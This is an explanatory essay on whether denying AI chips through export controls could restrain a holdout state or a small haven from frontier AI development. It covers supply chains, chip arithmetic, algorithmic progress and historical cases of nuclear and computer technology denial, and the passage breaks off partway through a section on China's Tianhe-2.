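# Can Denying AI Chips Restrain a Major Power, or Only Small States?

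## What supplier controls are and what a holdout needs

Under supplier controls, states that make a technology block its sale to others or require a license for it. In October 2022, the United States began to apply such controls broadly to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Nearly all of these chips depend on a handful of firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The US controls cover both the chips and the machines that make them, and mainly target China.

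Some researchers want to use the same tool for a different purpose, to support an agreement among states to limit dangerous AI development. The states that joined, called the parties, could refuse to sell chips to a holdout, a state that stays outside and keeps doing what the agreement forbids. A haven is a holdout, usually a small one, to which developers move to escape rules elsewhere. Refusal might work very differently on a haven with no chip factory than on a major power, meaning a state whose economy, engineers and industry could produce AI chips at scale. Today only China and the United States fit that description.

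The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It argues that most of the trouble non-parties could cause goes away if they "simply don't have the chips". Without large numbers of chips, the team argues, a state could not train a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) within a reasonable period, or run existing top models at a competitive cost, and the chips it already had would wear out and go out of date. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports. Each dual-use good on that group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply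 chain have a single company. Belfield also expects states to join an agreement partly to keep their access to chips.

Opponents accept this for small states but not for large ones. They argue that a large economy has the money and engineers to make the chips it cannot buy, and that the refusal gives it a reason to do so. Belfield accepts that denial encourages smuggling, training methods that need less computing power, and domestic supply chains. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a critique by the Washington think tank CSIS of an American plan to ration chips to much of the world, warned that broad denial could create the China-led alternative AI industry it was meant to prevent.

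The two camps disagree less than they seem to. MIRI's team says it would be "virtually impossible" for an outside country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition includes China, the United States and their close allies. Its draft treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), mentions China's emerging chip industry as a caveat. If one of the two major powers stays outside, the argument has to rest on how hard each step of chipmaking is for a rich and determined state to reproduce.

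### From design to finished chip

The first step in making an AI chip is design, which the American firm Nvidia leads. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, credits Nvidia with about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and with over 66% of the computing power in use. Google, Amazon and AMD also design their own chips, as does Huawei in China, which accounted for roughly 6% of chips in 2025. Nvidia therefore has substitutes, and design is the step where a holdout with good engineers has its best chance.

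Most AI chip designers don't own a factory and send their designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which forms the circuits on silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's fabrication at the most advanced processes. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in Arizona, Japan and Germany. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants that matter for AI chips below 20, few enough for inspectors to watch. China's largest foundry, SMIC, is a second-best alternative that makes Huawei's chips on an older process.

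TSMC in turn depends on machines that it cannot build. The hardest to replace is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes it commercially, and there is no substitute for it at the leading edge. ASML does not ship EUV machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

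A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. HBM is the chip's most expensive component. Three firms make most of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A holdout that lost access to one of them could buy from another, but if both governments blocked sales, it would have almost no other suppliers.

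The last step is packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit. TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). In 2025, packaging and HBM were the two tightest points in the supply chain. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Phones and other products took the rest of those wafers. A state with its own advanced factories could thus, in principle, switch wafers from phones to AI and still run short of memory and packaging. This makes withholding HBM attractive to supplier states.

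No single country, including the United States, controls the whole chip supply chain. US firms lead in design, but they rely on factories in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and memory largely from South Korea. An agreement to deny chips to anyone would need the support of most of these governments.

### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Dividing the size of a training run in FLOP by the speed of a chip in FLOP per second gives the chip time the run needs.

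Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit for lack of a better one, but notes that memory and software are also critical to what a chip can do. The unit probably overstates the capability of chips with good rated speed but poor memory.

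American export rules use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 2,000 × 8 gives a TPP of about 16,000. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, and 1,000 × 16 gives the same result. A manufacturer therefore cannot change a chip's score just by quoting its speed at a different precision.

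A November 2026 US rule requires exporters to get a license for chips bound for any data center that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 16,000 TPP per H100, that is 750 H100s, the same figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch.

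### The legal tools

The basic tool is the export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export office of the US Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds, and anyone who wants to send a chip above them to a restricted destination must first apply for a license. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original rules of October 7, 2022. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, from the trade law firm ST&R, explains that the requirement also covers sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country, wherever the company itself is located. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same requirement as its parent.

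Much depends on how officials review license applications. They refuse nearly all of them under a presumption of denial but may approve many under case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 (a stronger relative of the H100) and chips no more powerful than the H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. Washington had tightened its rules in 2023, extended them to a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, and partly loosened them later that year. An agreement that relies on a decade of denial would need suppliers with more stable policies.

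Supplier states can also withhold the equipment and components needed to make AI chips. The United States and several allies control exports of EUV machines and of components such as HBM. Machines warrant stricter controls than chips because a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a machine goes on producing chips for years. MIRI's draft treaty presumes approval for chip sales between parties but not for equipment sales, out of concern that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, goes further on China and recommends barring all exports to it of DUV immersion machines, the more advanced type of the older DUV generation. If IFP is right that such a ban would halt the growth of Chinese AI chipmaking, supplier controls can restrain a major power too, through equipment rather than chips.

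Finally, American law covers some goods that no American firm made. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item can need a US license if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as chip factories everywhere do. The rule let Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, which is why Huawei now builds its chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

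None of these tools tracks a chip after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls depend on abilities they do not provide. Someone must be able to check who uses a chip and for what, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power over a network or pooling weaker chips. Renting was legal for Chinese companies until the rule of November 2026, which makes exporters and data center operators responsible for part of the checking.

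### Who has the computing power

Estimates of national shares differ because they count different things. Epoch AI has published three.

| What Epoch AI counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips by the company that owns them | End of 2025 | 71%, for five firms alone | Just over 5% |
| Computing power by country of destination | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of large chip clusters by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |

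The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the five firms are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The destination figures, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, are based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, so they include chips that China makes for itself. Germany, Japan and France play minor roles in Epoch AI's count of clusters. If the United States and China together received about 82% of the computing power delivered since 2022, all other countries shared the remaining 18% or so, and American companies own some of that.

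The American share is also growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's import data, puts it at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

The ownership count omits a large number of smuggled chips. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, so the total is near 20 million and China's 5% share is near one million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the median raises China's share to about 8%.

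Shares of computing power are a useful measure in a race, where the aim is to stay ahead, as today's American controls mostly try to do. An agreement to limit dangerous AI, however, has to keep a holdout below the amount of computing power that a dangerous model requires, and that amount does not rise when Google buys more chips. By the arithmetic above, China's 8% share is more than 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

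### Four questions for every case

A holdout must be able to fabricate and package chips and make their memory, all in quantity, as well as design them. China has a domestic version of each step, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Knowing that a state has a chip industry therefore doesn't settle whether it can hold out, because the quantity and quality of its chips both matter.

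A state that cannot make enough chips can smuggle them or rent them in someone else's data center. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that these two routes probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. MIRI's treaty text leaves room to close the rental route by banning non-parties from renting chips in party states, and even from using AI models there over a network.

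How long denial works depends partly on how quickly a holdout's chips become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. That figure describes companies that could buy something better, and a state with no replacements would keep its old chips running for longer. New factories also take years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The report makes this point about established manufacturers, and a newcomer without ASML's machines would presumably be slower. Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, reduces the number of chips a given capability requires. MIRI's team concedes that in the extreme this could cancel a coalition's advantage, but expects that to take a state with few chips many years.

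A holdout's ability to retaliate also matters. A small state that loses access to chips can complain or look for another patron, but a major power can also withhold materials, goods or a market that the supplier states need. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which suggests that the United States would fare better in a complete break. The break could still be very expensive for it, and governments that have to pay for a denial may give it up long before the holdout runs out of chips.

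## A small state with no chip industry

Suppose a small, rich state stays outside an agreement and invites an AI developer to train a frontier model on its territory. The state has money, land and electricity but no chip factory, so every AI chip in the data center has to come from abroad. If other countries refuse to supply the chips, the harm depends first on how many the developer needs.

### The size of the order

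The number of chips follows from the size of the training run:

chips = FLOP in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training)

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In training, chips fall well short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from one another, so this estimate assumes they reach 35% of it. Over a 90-day run, or about 7.8 million seconds, one H100 then performs about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take about 37,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, would take about 370.

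The 35% is the weakest input. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumes 50% and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's speed, when it prices training runs. At 50% the haven needs about 26,000 chips, or about 13,000 with 8-bit arithmetic as well. The haven could also train for longer than 90 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training, and with the other inputs unchanged, training for a full year would cut the requirement to about 9,000 chips. However, the formula covers only the final run, and developers also need chips for experiments, failed attempts and serving the finished model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for all its work at the end of 2025, about 46 times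 the 37,000.

The haven's data center would need between 40 and 60 megawatts, judging by two larger examples. OpenAI's chips drew on 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, or about 1.6 kilowatts each. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI's draft, so the chips for the larger run would cost a little over $1.1 billion. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent including buildings and power. At that rate, the haven would spend about $1.8 billion in all.

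*International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's largest published estimate is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would take about 184,000 H100s. The true maximum may well be higher, since Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. At the lower end, MIRI's draft lists the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 1,500 H100s for 90 days.

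### Why refusal works at first

A rich state could afford $1.8 billion, but it could not easily find a seller because there are so few producers. It could avoid this problem if there were a way to make AI chips without giant factories. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, thinks this is unlikely in the near term because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips with enriched uranium because both require an intricate industrial process and both are physical objects that a government can stop at a border, unlike an algorithm.

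Refusal also costs the suppliers very little, because the haven wants only about 0.2% of the world's stock of H100-equivalents. A government might balk at losing the Chinese market but would hardly notice losing this one. However, a small amount of smuggling can fill such a small order. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is about 18 times what the haven needs.

Even if one shipment got through, the haven would have trouble keeping up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. To keep pace, the haven would have to order five times as much computing power the next year, pay more than three times as much for it, and buy it from the same few sellers.

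It is harder to say how quickly the chips in the first shipment would fail. Tom's Hardware reported a claim by an unnamed Alphabet specialist, whose identity it could not verify, that data center chips last one to two years in heavy use, and three at most. The evidence for longer lives is also mostly anecdotal. Google says that it has eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at full utilization, a claim that Fortune (2025) repeats. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. He also cites an anonymous account of a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its chips in six years. Before the AI boom, cloud companies assumed lives of about six years, according to the South China Morning Post.

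If the unnamed specialist is right, the haven's 37,000 chips will be scrap within three years. If the university's experience is typical, about 30,000 will still work after six. Chips that still work can be obsolete, however. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an operator with limited electricity will replace old chips when newer ones earn several times as much per kilowatt, and that old chips eventually earn less than their power costs. Leading chips last a median of 3.9 years in frontier training, and the five recent designs in Epoch AI's data ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

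A government that wants a particular model and has no newer chips can keep running its old ones if it pays for the electricity. The ageing of its chips would leave a haven unable to compete with the leaders within a few years, but would do much less to stop it from repeating, late and inefficiently, a training run the leaders had already done.

### How algorithmic progress shrinks the order

If better training methods cut the number of chips needed threefold each year, a training run that takes 37,000 H100s today would take about 1,400 in three years. At sixfold a year, it would take about 170. Estimates of the annual rate vary more widely than threefold to sixfold.

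The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result as a halving of the computing power needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. More exactly, that is a 2.7-fold cut per year, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. After three years at the central rate, the haven would need about 1,900 chips, with a range of 140 to 6,400 across the interval. The study covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It leaves out later refinements, which have produced much of the recent progress.

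The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using scores from 38 tests, and modeled a model's capability C as

C = k · log F + b

where F is the FLOP used in training, k is the gain from additional computing power, and b is the quality of the methods. To isolate k, they looked at families of models that share one training recipe and differ in size, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The FLOP needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Everything depends on k, and only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, had enough data. One gives a fourfold cut per year, another fivefold and the third twentyfold, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 to 50.

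Neither number quite describes the haven, because it would be copying a capability that others had already reached. A copier knows that the goal is attainable, can learn from published methods, and can train on the output of existing models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to measure directly how fast the computing power needed to catch up falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing power than any before them. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median cut across levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold. After allowing for other evidence, the author estimates a 20-fold cut a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

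A commenter objected that the yearly cuts at individual levels ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold, too wide a spread for a reliable method, and that two famously wasteful models set the starting points. The author removed those two models and still got a median cut of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the second objection. Other doubts remain because developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and newer models do more of their computing when they answer questions, so they need less for training but more in use. Even so, the commenter forecast a 13-fold cut for one level over the following year and agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for copying.

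| Yearly cut in computing power needed | H100s after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2012–2023 estimate) | 20,500 | 11,500 | 6,400 |
| 3-fold (that estimate, rounded) | 12,200 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 6,100 | 1,000 | 170 |
| 20-fold (LessWrong post) | 1,800 | 90 | 5 |

All four rows assume that savings found in large runs carry over to small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this. An earlier estimate attributed a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to better methods. The MIT team removed the period's main innovations from a small model one at a time, measured how much more computing power it then needed, and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. With other innovations from the literature, the total was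 still below 100-fold. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design was about 8-fold at an easy level of performance and 29-fold at a harder one, and it kept growing with scale.

A hundredfold gain over eleven years is only about 1.5-fold a year, and at that pace the haven would still need about 10,000 chips after three years. This is the most favorable finding for denial in this literature, but it may not apply here. The models in the MIT experiments had at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Even a run on 170 H100s is far larger than those experiments, so the savings may continue until the haven's order is very small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past progress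 as favoring large runs, and in its extreme case a developer that stops adding computing power eventually stagnates. But the paper leaves open the possibility that a developer with a fixed stock of chips might find methods suited to small runs, as university labs already do to some extent, and a haven under denial would have a strong reason to try.

Which developer moves there may matter as much as the year it moves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the computing power needed for modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold over the period it covers, and that some developers needed up to 61 times as much as others to reach the same level. If the computing power needed falls threefold each year, a 61-fold gap equals nearly four years of progress. A haven that attracts a mediocre company could therefore need far more chips than the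 formula gives, while a good team from a frontier lab would bring several years of efficiency gains.

### Staying behind the frontier and staying below a danger line

Whether this erosion defeats denial depends on the goal of denial. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. Under the access effect, a given capability costs less, so more actors can reach it. Under the performance effect, every actor, including the biggest spenders, gets more capability from the same spending. If the leaders keep investing, they can stay ahead of a haven with few chips indefinitely, even as the haven keeps acquiring older capabilities.

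The lead does nothing about a capability that is dangerous at a fixed level. Suppose that a 10²⁶ FLOP run today yields a model able to help build a biological weapon, and that the haven has N chips. If the computing power necessary for that model falls by a factor r each year, the haven can train it after

years = log(37,000 ÷ N) ÷ log(r)

A haven with 1,000 H100s waits about 3.3 years at the threefold rate, 2 years at sixfold and 1.2 years at 20-fold. With 100 chips it waits 5.4, 3.3 and 2 years. Stricter denial therefore adds little delay, since cutting the haven's stock to a tenth adds about two years at the threefold rate and only nine months at 20-fold. Even with 16 chips, it would get there in about seven years at threefold. Barnett describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model and controls on computing power no longer work.

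Those years are useful if the leaders spend them building defenses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that countries with more chips could use their stronger models to blunt the threat from weaker ones. This is plausible in cybersecurity, where a better model can find and close weaknesses before a worse one exploits them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it holds everywhere, and give the example of a toxic agent that a fairly weak model could design but a much stronger one might not find a cure for. In such fields, a lead over the haven offers little protection. The lead also shrinks where capability has a ceiling, because the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up.

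An agreement that halts frontier development deliberately gives up the performance effect. The parties would cap the size of their training runs, and a haven with 370 H100s, worth about $12 million, could match the largest run that MIRI's draft would allow them. Their lead would then consist of the models they already had. The agreement would slow the erosion of that lead if it also restricted research into better training methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Today's rates of progress reflect thousands of researchers and very large experiments, so a haven with a few hundred chips and a handful of recruits would presumably progress much more slowly. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, which should make a recruitment drive hard to hide, though a haven might recruit openly. He lists researchers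 moving to uncooperative states among the ways a research ban could fail, so a small state might attract researchers before it obtains the chips.

### What the haven can do without a large order

The cheapest alternative to training a model is to download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run and adapt the model. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them, at about $500,000, could hold such a model with some room to spare. Smaller models need even less, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) observes that many advanced models can run on Apple's MacBooks. Export rules do not restrict MacBooks, so supplier controls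 on data center chips cannot prevent this use.

A haven that depends on downloads gets only the models others release, so it trails the best closed models by as long as open models do. It can also run few copies. Sixteen chips might serve one research group, but a state that wanted thousands of AI agents writing software or probing foreign networks around the clock would still need many chips, so denying them would constrain it. This limit loosens over time because, even leaving aside falling chip prices, better methods cut the cost of running a model about as fast as the cost of pretraining one, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At a threefold yearly improvement, after three years 16 chips would do work that now takes more than 400.

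If a model is dangerous as downloaded, denying chips to the haven comes too late. The parties would have to control clusters of a few chips everywhere, including inside their own borders, and Barnett classes the release of such a model as almost impossible to reverse. For this purpose, the parties' rules on what their own companies can publish matter more than their limits on sales abroad.

A state that expects an agreement can also buy chips before it begins. Barnett warns that governments might do this, and that states unwilling to open military data centers to inspectors could hide some of the chips. He expects finding chips already sold to be much harder than tracking new production, so a supplier coalition formed in 2028 would have a harder task than one formed today. The haven's stock would then become more useful each year for reaching old capabilities, because better methods reduce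 the computing needed faster than chips would break down at any plausible rate except the unnamed specialist's.

Some analysts would count ordinary computers as well. Yardeni Research, an investment advisory firm that Fortune cites, describes networks that pool unused chips in homes, offices and cryptocurrency servers, and also draw on gaming hardware. This looks far-fetched for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and home connections are slow. *International Security Applications* considers training across large numbers of home computers unlikely ever to be feasible. Barnett worries more about a developer linking many small data centers, each below the size an agreement monitors.

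Finally, the haven's developer can rent chips in another country instead of importing them. Companies already make much larger deals. Anthropic has agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, eight times what the haven's run requires.

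## Earlier denials of nuclear and computer technology

Governments have refused to sell strategic technology to their rivals since the 1940s, and the results have depended heavily on what the target could already do for itself. Libya and Pakistan wanted equipment for enriching uranium, while the Soviet Union and China wanted computers and the chips inside them. Of the four, Libya had the weakest industry and China by far the strongest.

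Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1% in natural uranium to about 90% in a typical bomb. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope collects near the wall. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates the rules on selling nuclear equipment. India's nuclear test in 1974, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, led seven exporting governments, including the Soviet Union, to agree on common conditions. They published them in 1978. Each member applies them through its own law rather than under a treaty, and changes need consensus. At first the conditions covered complete nuclear plants much better than the parts that go into them. The group added general industrial goods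 with nuclear uses only in 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a large secret program in Iraq. In 2008, at Washington's urging, it exempted India, by then a large market and a useful partner, from its main condition, which requires international inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites.

### Libya

Libya had oil money but very little industry. Muammar Gaddafi's government sought a nuclear bomb, or the means to make one, from the early 1970s, and most sellers turned it away. Belgium backed out of a large nuclear contract in 1984 under American pressure. A foreign engineer spent much of the 1980s trying to build centrifuges in Libya, but he still had no working machine by the early 1990s.

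From 1997 Libya bought enrichment equipment it could not make from A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment work and who sold its technology through a private network of traders and workshops. The network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more, and later supplied drawings of a weapon. Libya also ordered 10,000 more powerful centrifuges, but the parts that arrived for that order did not include rotors, the spinning cylinders that are hardest to make. Libyan engineers first ran a single centrifuge successfully in 2000, and by 2002 they had assembled one cascade of nine.

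In October 2003 American and British officials had a cargo ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where searchers found thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya had been negotiating secretly with the two governments since March, and in December it renounced its nuclear weapons program.

Supplier controls only partly explain why Libya gave up its nuclear program. They had kept Libya from buying a plant openly for about 25 years, but the program still made little progress after Khan's network got around them. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who compared Libya with Iraq, attributes this to a state too weak to manage a large technical project. Gaddafi also had other reasons to give up the program, including years of sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing and the American invasion of Iraq. An AI haven would not necessarily share Libya's main weakness, because AI chips arrive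 ready to use and a developer that moved there would bring its own engineers.

### Pakistan

Pakistan was poorer than Libya but had more engineers and a better-run program. Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He came home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts. Pakistani agents then bought special steel, vacuum equipment and electrical converters from European companies, often legally, because the control lists did not yet include those goods. When Britain stopped the sale of one kind of converter, the agents tried to buy its components through Canada.

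Pakistan had highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s and could probably have assembled a bomb by the middle or end of that decade. Its enrichment effort took about ten years. It held its first tests in May 1998, about two weeks after India tested again.

Denial did more to slow Pakistan's other route to a bomb, through plutonium. France agreed in 1976 to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, but canceled the deal in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan's own plutonium reactor did not start until 1998, about two decades later. Meanwhile, Pakistan completed the uranium route with parts from the supplier countries' own companies.

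Pakistan also had help from China, which by Khan's later account gave it a weapon design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in the early 1980s. China did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group at the time. U.S. commitment varied too. The United States cut off aid over the enrichment plant in 1979, resumed it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. Pakistan produced its first bomb material during this period.

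### The Soviet Union

The United States and its Western European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan. Members worked without a treaty. They agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial goods, enforced them through national law, and could each veto another member's request for an exception. The industrial list covered advanced computers and the equipment for making chips.

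The target was the Soviet Union, one of the world's two strongest military powers. It tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957, and in the 1960s its engineers designed respectable computers of their own, such as the BESM-6. At the end of that decade the government chose to copy IBM's System/360 instead, largely to use the software already written for it. IBM had delivered the first System/360 machines in 1965. The Soviet and Eastern European copies went into production around 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

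Chips were harder to copy. An engineer can photograph a finished chip layer by layer and redraw its circuits, but the photographs do not show the temperatures, chemicals and timing needed to make it reliably. In the mid-1980s, Soviet plants were producing a copy of the 8086 processor, which Intel had launched in 1978. Intel released the far more powerful 80386 in 1985.

Soviet intelligence also collected Western equipment on a large scale. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an advanced American VAX computer that a dealer had routed through South Africa. Other shipments got through, including milling machines and controllers that Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, which helped it make quieter submarine propellers. A few machines were enough for propellers, but a chip industry needs whole production lines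 and a constant flow of spare parts, very pure chemicals and technicians who know the equipment. Smugglers could not supply all that for long.

Historians do not attribute most of the Soviet lag to CoCom. Chris Miller, who has written a history of the chip industry, blames the Soviet decision to copy American chips, which meant that American companies set the direction of Soviet work. He also points to political interference, dependence on military customers, and the lack of an international supply chain. CoCom was partly responsible for the last of these. It also blocked some purchases directly, though governments made exceptions. In 1977 the American government refused to let the Soviet Union buy a Cyber 76, one of the fastest computers of the time. But a planned economy that rewarded factories for volume would probably have fallen behind in chips even with free trade.

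The lag hurt Soviet weapons only where they depended on the newest electronics. The Soviet Union designed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s with very modest computers, and by the 1970s its nuclear arsenal rivaled the American one. But it fell behind in precise conventional weapons, which Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, warned in 1984 were becoming almost as effective as nuclear ones. CoCom seems to have helped widen the gap in a fast-moving technology without keeping the Soviet Union from capabilities that needed only a fixed amount of computing.

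CoCom lasted 45 years despite disputes among its members. In 1982 Washington tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their firms to honor the contracts, and Washington backed down within months. CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### China and Tianhe-2

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) built Tianhe-2, China's best-known computer in 2013. Tianhe-2 led the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a test that solves a very large set of linear equations. It reached 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 thousand trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers. Most of that speed came from Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators. According to TOP500, the original plan was to install a newer Xeon Phi and have the first machine above 100 petaflops in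 2016.

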